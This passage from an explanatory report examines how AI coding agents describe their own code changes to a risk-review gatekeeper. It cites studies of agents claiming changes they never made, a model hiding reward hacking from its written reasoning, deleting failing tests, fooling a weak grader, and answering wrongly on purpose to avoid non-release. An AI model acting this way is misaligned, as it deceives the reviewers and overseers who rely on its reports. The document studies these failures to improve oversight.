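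Detailed descriptions can help AI reviewers too. Language models that trace a security fault back to the change that introduced it performed best on Linux, according to *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026). This is probably because the Linux commit messages were unusually detailed and often named the change responsible. The same methods did worse on three other sets of code, where one message said only "Fixed #2581". Kurup and colleagues cite an earlier model that read both code and commit messages and kept 85% to 90% of its performance with the code alone, so the messages helped, but much less than the code.

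Some faults are visible only to someone who knows what the code is meant to do. If a friend-suggestion feature shows people up to 50 kilometres away, that may be the design or a mistake. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a model should first judge the code's security without the description, then use the description to check whether the code does what its author intended. This keeps most of the description's benefit without letting it influence the first judgement.

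A developer can also use the description to explain why something that looks risky is harmless. For example, the feature may read an exact location only to work out the city and then discard it. As with a claimed safeguard, the gatekeeper should lower the rating only once someone has confirmed the explanation, though it could raise a rating on the developer's word alone.

That rule can put candid teams at a disadvantage. A team that admits its feature will appeal to teenagers goes to full review, while a team that says nothing about age may get a low rating if the code looks harmless. Asking specific questions and treating blank answers as the worst case make silence less advantageous, but a team can still give a false answer about its users that a code review won't reveal.

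The gatekeeper can at least make a low rating depend on the forecast behind it. If a team says its feature will reach 50,000 people, the company could let the rating lapse and review the feature again once it has more than 50,000 users.

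## What changes when the developer is an AI agent?

An AI coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, and it often writes both a code change and the description that reviewers read. With some tools, a person only has to assign the task. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how GitHub Copilot takes a reported issue, writes the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a title and a description. The gatekeeper may then be rating a description that no person wrote.

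### How often agents misdescribe their changes

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examines 23,247 of them from popular projects. The description clearly failed to match the code in 406 of these, or 1.7%.

They measured this with a score from 0 to 1 and counted anything below 0.61 as a mismatch. Whether the agent had changed the types of file it mentioned, such as tests, made up 40% of the score. Whether the description was long enough for the amount of code and whether its wording suited the type of task made up 30% each. Two of the researchers also manually classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions matched the code only partly or not at all.

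| Agent | Share of pull requests with a clear mismatch | Most common problem in the hand-checked cases |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% | Claims changes it did not make (74%) |
| Cursor | 4.5% | Leaves out significant changes (53%) |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | Too few cases to say |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% | Leaves out significant changes (42%) |
| Devin | 0.4% | Leaves out significant changes (41%) |

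In 45.4% of the hand-checked cases across all five agents, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it wrote only generic or placeholder text. False claims could be as dangerous as omissions in a risk review. If an agent falsely reports adding an age check, the gatekeeper may lower the risk rating because of a safeguard that does not exist.

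The 1.7% figure probably understates how many descriptions are inaccurate. It leaves out partial mismatches, and when Gong and colleagues tested the score on 600 hand-labelled pull requests, it detected only 55% of the clear mismatches. The figure is also a very weak measure of risk, because the score does not depend on what the code does. A long description that named the right files but included the false claim "uses no location data" would pass.

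Some of the mismatches may be unfinished drafts, though. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Projects accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's mismatched pull requests. The study did not measure descriptions written by people, so it cannot show whether agents' descriptions are worse. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the dataset covers December 2024 to August 2025, so the agents are also old.

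### What takes the place of a fine

An agent's behaviour depends largely on its training, not on personal stakes such as a bonus or a launch. During training, a company scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the company gives high scores to descriptions that the gatekeeper rates as low-risk, the model will tend to write more of them. Those descriptions can then understate the risk without anyone, including the model, having planned to deceive.

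A team can produce the same effect without training anything. If it tries five sets of instructions for its agent and keeps the set that gets changes through review fastest, it may have picked the one that leads the agent to play down risk.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training favours a bluff. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can test. The answer "correct" earns its reward unchecked, so on a buggy program it is a bluff that always pays. Let *b* be the reward for "correct", *r* the reward for a working counterexample, and *p* the chance that the model's counterexample works. To a first approximation, training favours honesty when

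*p* × *r* > *b*

Suppose "correct" earns 1 point and the model's counterexamples work 70% of the time. If a working counterexample earns 1.2 points, an honest attempt averages 0.84 points, so training favours bluffing with "correct". Raising the reward to 1.6 points lifts that average to 1.12, and training then favours honesty. This resembles the deterrence condition for people, except that the model needs no estimate of the odds, because training strengthens whichever answer has scored better.

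In experiments on small models, no run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. In some runs a little below it, the model stayed honest because it got better at finding counterexamples before it came to rely on bluffing. But rewarding the honest answer three times as much as the bluff led two code models to call about half of the correct programs buggy. A company that rewarded its agents for every risk they reported might similarly get a lot of false alarms.

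When the reward ignores the report, as it often does, an agent's candour may depend on luck. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. Across the runs, the model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. It presented a wrong answer as correct in 9% to 28% of failures. In a further test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered tiny rounding errors, and the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

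Larger models also varied widely, though their ability also varied more. If the same is true of coding agents, an update could make an agent's descriptions much less candid while barely changing its coding scores. A company should therefore recheck the accuracy of the descriptions after every update.

Rewarding models for admitting ignorance can reduce their wrong answers. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models partial credit for answering "I don't know". On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Adding partial credit to standard training methods was unreliable because some models learned to give up on everything, so the researchers also had to change the training objective. An agent trained this way might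 write "I could not tell whether the shared library reads location", which is more useful to a gatekeeper than a confident "no".

### Error, habit and concealment

Suppose an agent builds the feature that suggests nearby friends and leaves location history out of its description. The agent may not have known that the feature uses location history, may have learned to write short and cheerful descriptions, or may have left it out to get a low risk rating.

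| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Error | The agent's log shows that it never saw the code that reads location history, and its other mistakes overstate risk about as often as they understate it |
| Learned habit | The log contains the fact, and the agent leaves it out equally often whether or not the description affects the review |
| Strategic concealment | The agent leaves the fact out more often when the description decides the review, and its reasoning or notes give avoiding review as the aim |

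Some of this evidence is easier to get from an agent than from a person. An agent can leave a complete log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. A company can also vary the stakes more cleanly than with human teams, by giving the agent the same task 200 times and changing only the sentence about what the description is for. If the agent omits location history more often when the description decides the review, it may only have learned to write more reassuringly whenever the word "review" appears, so its reasoning matters too.

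A fact's presence in the log also does not prove that the model used it. Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead. On one set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from a model's internal activity after training had taught it to bluff. They used a simple classifier fitted before that training. The model was therefore probably not bluffing out of ignorance, but the result does not show that it planned to deceive, since the reward is enough to explain the behaviour.

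Agents sometimes reveal a problem but present it as a success. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which two judges agreed that the agent had cheated to raise its score. In 42.7% of them, the agent wrote about the shortcut but treated it as a successful strategy. This is closer to minimising the problem than to concealing it, because a careful reviewer would have learned from the text what had happened. A gatekeeper that rated the text's tone might still miss it.

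If an agent understates risk by mistake, it needs better access to the facts, as a human developer would. If it does so out of habit, the remedy is to change what training rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the evidence suggests that the agent understates risk strategically, the company should stop letting its changes skip full review.

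### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

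During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

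In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence in the other run. Two runs are not many, given how much candour varied by chance in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, but we would expect this result. A model that takes a shortcut and says so can avoid the penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. It may lose the reward for passing the test if it stops taking the shortcut, but it loses nothing by leaving out the mention.

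Penalising the conduct itself removes the second option. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) penalised a small coding model whenever a detector flagged a shortcut, such as deleting a test that the model's code would fail. The detector read the model's internal activity and was trained on labels based on the final code and tests, so it did not rely on the model admitting anything. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions. The model and tasks differ from Google's, so the two results are not a controlled comparison.

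A company can create Google's problem without interfering with anyone's reasoning if it scores its coding agents by how many of their changes avoid full review. An agent would then lose points for mentioning that it uses location history, but not for using the same data without mentioning it. The company could instead score agents on the risk it finds in the artefact, so that they gain nothing by omitting information. It should also not count a full review against an agent that asked for one.

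### Rewarding a model for admitting its faults

Another approach is to give the model a separate place to report its faults and reward it there only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a test of this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives a request for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test and admits it therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating. This is more generous than the leniency that regulators offer companies, but the confession reward gives the model no extra reason to cheat, because an honest report of good conduct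 also earns that reward.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour.

In a second, more surprising experiment, the researchers used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions, and set tasks that required sentences of exact lengths. The model learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

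Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that a model that cheats on a task may still confess because telling the truth is easy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Once it has cheated, it can show exactly how. If the grader accepts that honest account more than half the time, and accepts a false denial only half the time, confessing has the higher expected reward.

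This argument works best for admissions. A grader can easily check "I deleted the failing test", but checking "I did nothing wrong" can be as hard as checking the work itself. If an agent doesn't mention location history in its confession and the grader can't tell, training will reward the omission. Access records would help because the grader could compare the confession with them.

When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused or had not noticed its mistake, so a confession would not help much with the shared library that requests a user's location without the developer's knowledge. The follow-up by Barak and colleagues also found one test on which confessions seemed to get worse after training. The model had been told that a high score would prevent its release, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. It often admitted the wrong answers but not why it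 had given them. Most of these cases were borderline. An agent that reports which data a feature uses, but not what the data is for, would leave a similar gap. The researchers add that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask and reveal nothing about the ones they did not think of.

Models can also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was asked about four traits that nobody had trained into it, and it admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. One of the traits was inventing citations, which a model may well do without being trained to, so some of Llama's confessions could have been true.

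Two other methods also train models to be honest. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), those models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model does that task, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights the model uses for it.

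No one appears to have tested these methods on descriptions for a risk review. A company could ask an agent for a confession after each change and send the change to full review if the confession mentions something the description left out. The company would have to keep the result of that review out of the agent's training score, or it would again penalise the agent for disclosing.

### When the author and the gatekeeper think alike

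If a gatekeeper rates the artefact before reading the agent's description, the agent's wording can't influence that rating, but both models can still make the same mistake. Suppose the agent overlooks that listing the nearest friends first can reveal where someone lives. It will not mention the risk, and a gatekeeper built on the same model may also overlook it when reading the code.

A second check adds little if it shares the first one's blind spots, which was also the worry about Anthropic's four sub-claims. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family have this problem. Without an outside specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself, not against what people wanted.

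Measurements suggest that the overlap is large but not complete. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that, on one leaderboard in that research, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from wrong answers that would tempt human reviewers too.

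Song tested reviewers more directly, on 30 pieces of code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. When Opus 4.6 did both reviews, 52.2% of the errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% when the models differed.

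The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the author model. Song could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews. The errors were also planted, so they were not necessarily mistakes that the author model tends to make. The experiment shows that different models catch different errors, but it may miss the worst blind spots they share.

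A company that builds its gatekeeper on a different model should choose a capable one and still expect it to miss some problems, since even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors. Fixed rules and access records have another advantage here because a permission to read location history appears in the record even if neither model flags it as a risk.

The company could also test for shared blind spots using the agent's past failures. It would collect, say, 50 changes in which the agent introduced a fault that people later discovered, and run each candidate gatekeeper on them. If a gatekeeper built on the agent's own model missed 40 of the faults and another missed 25, the company would have good reason to choose the second, even if both did equally well on planted faults.
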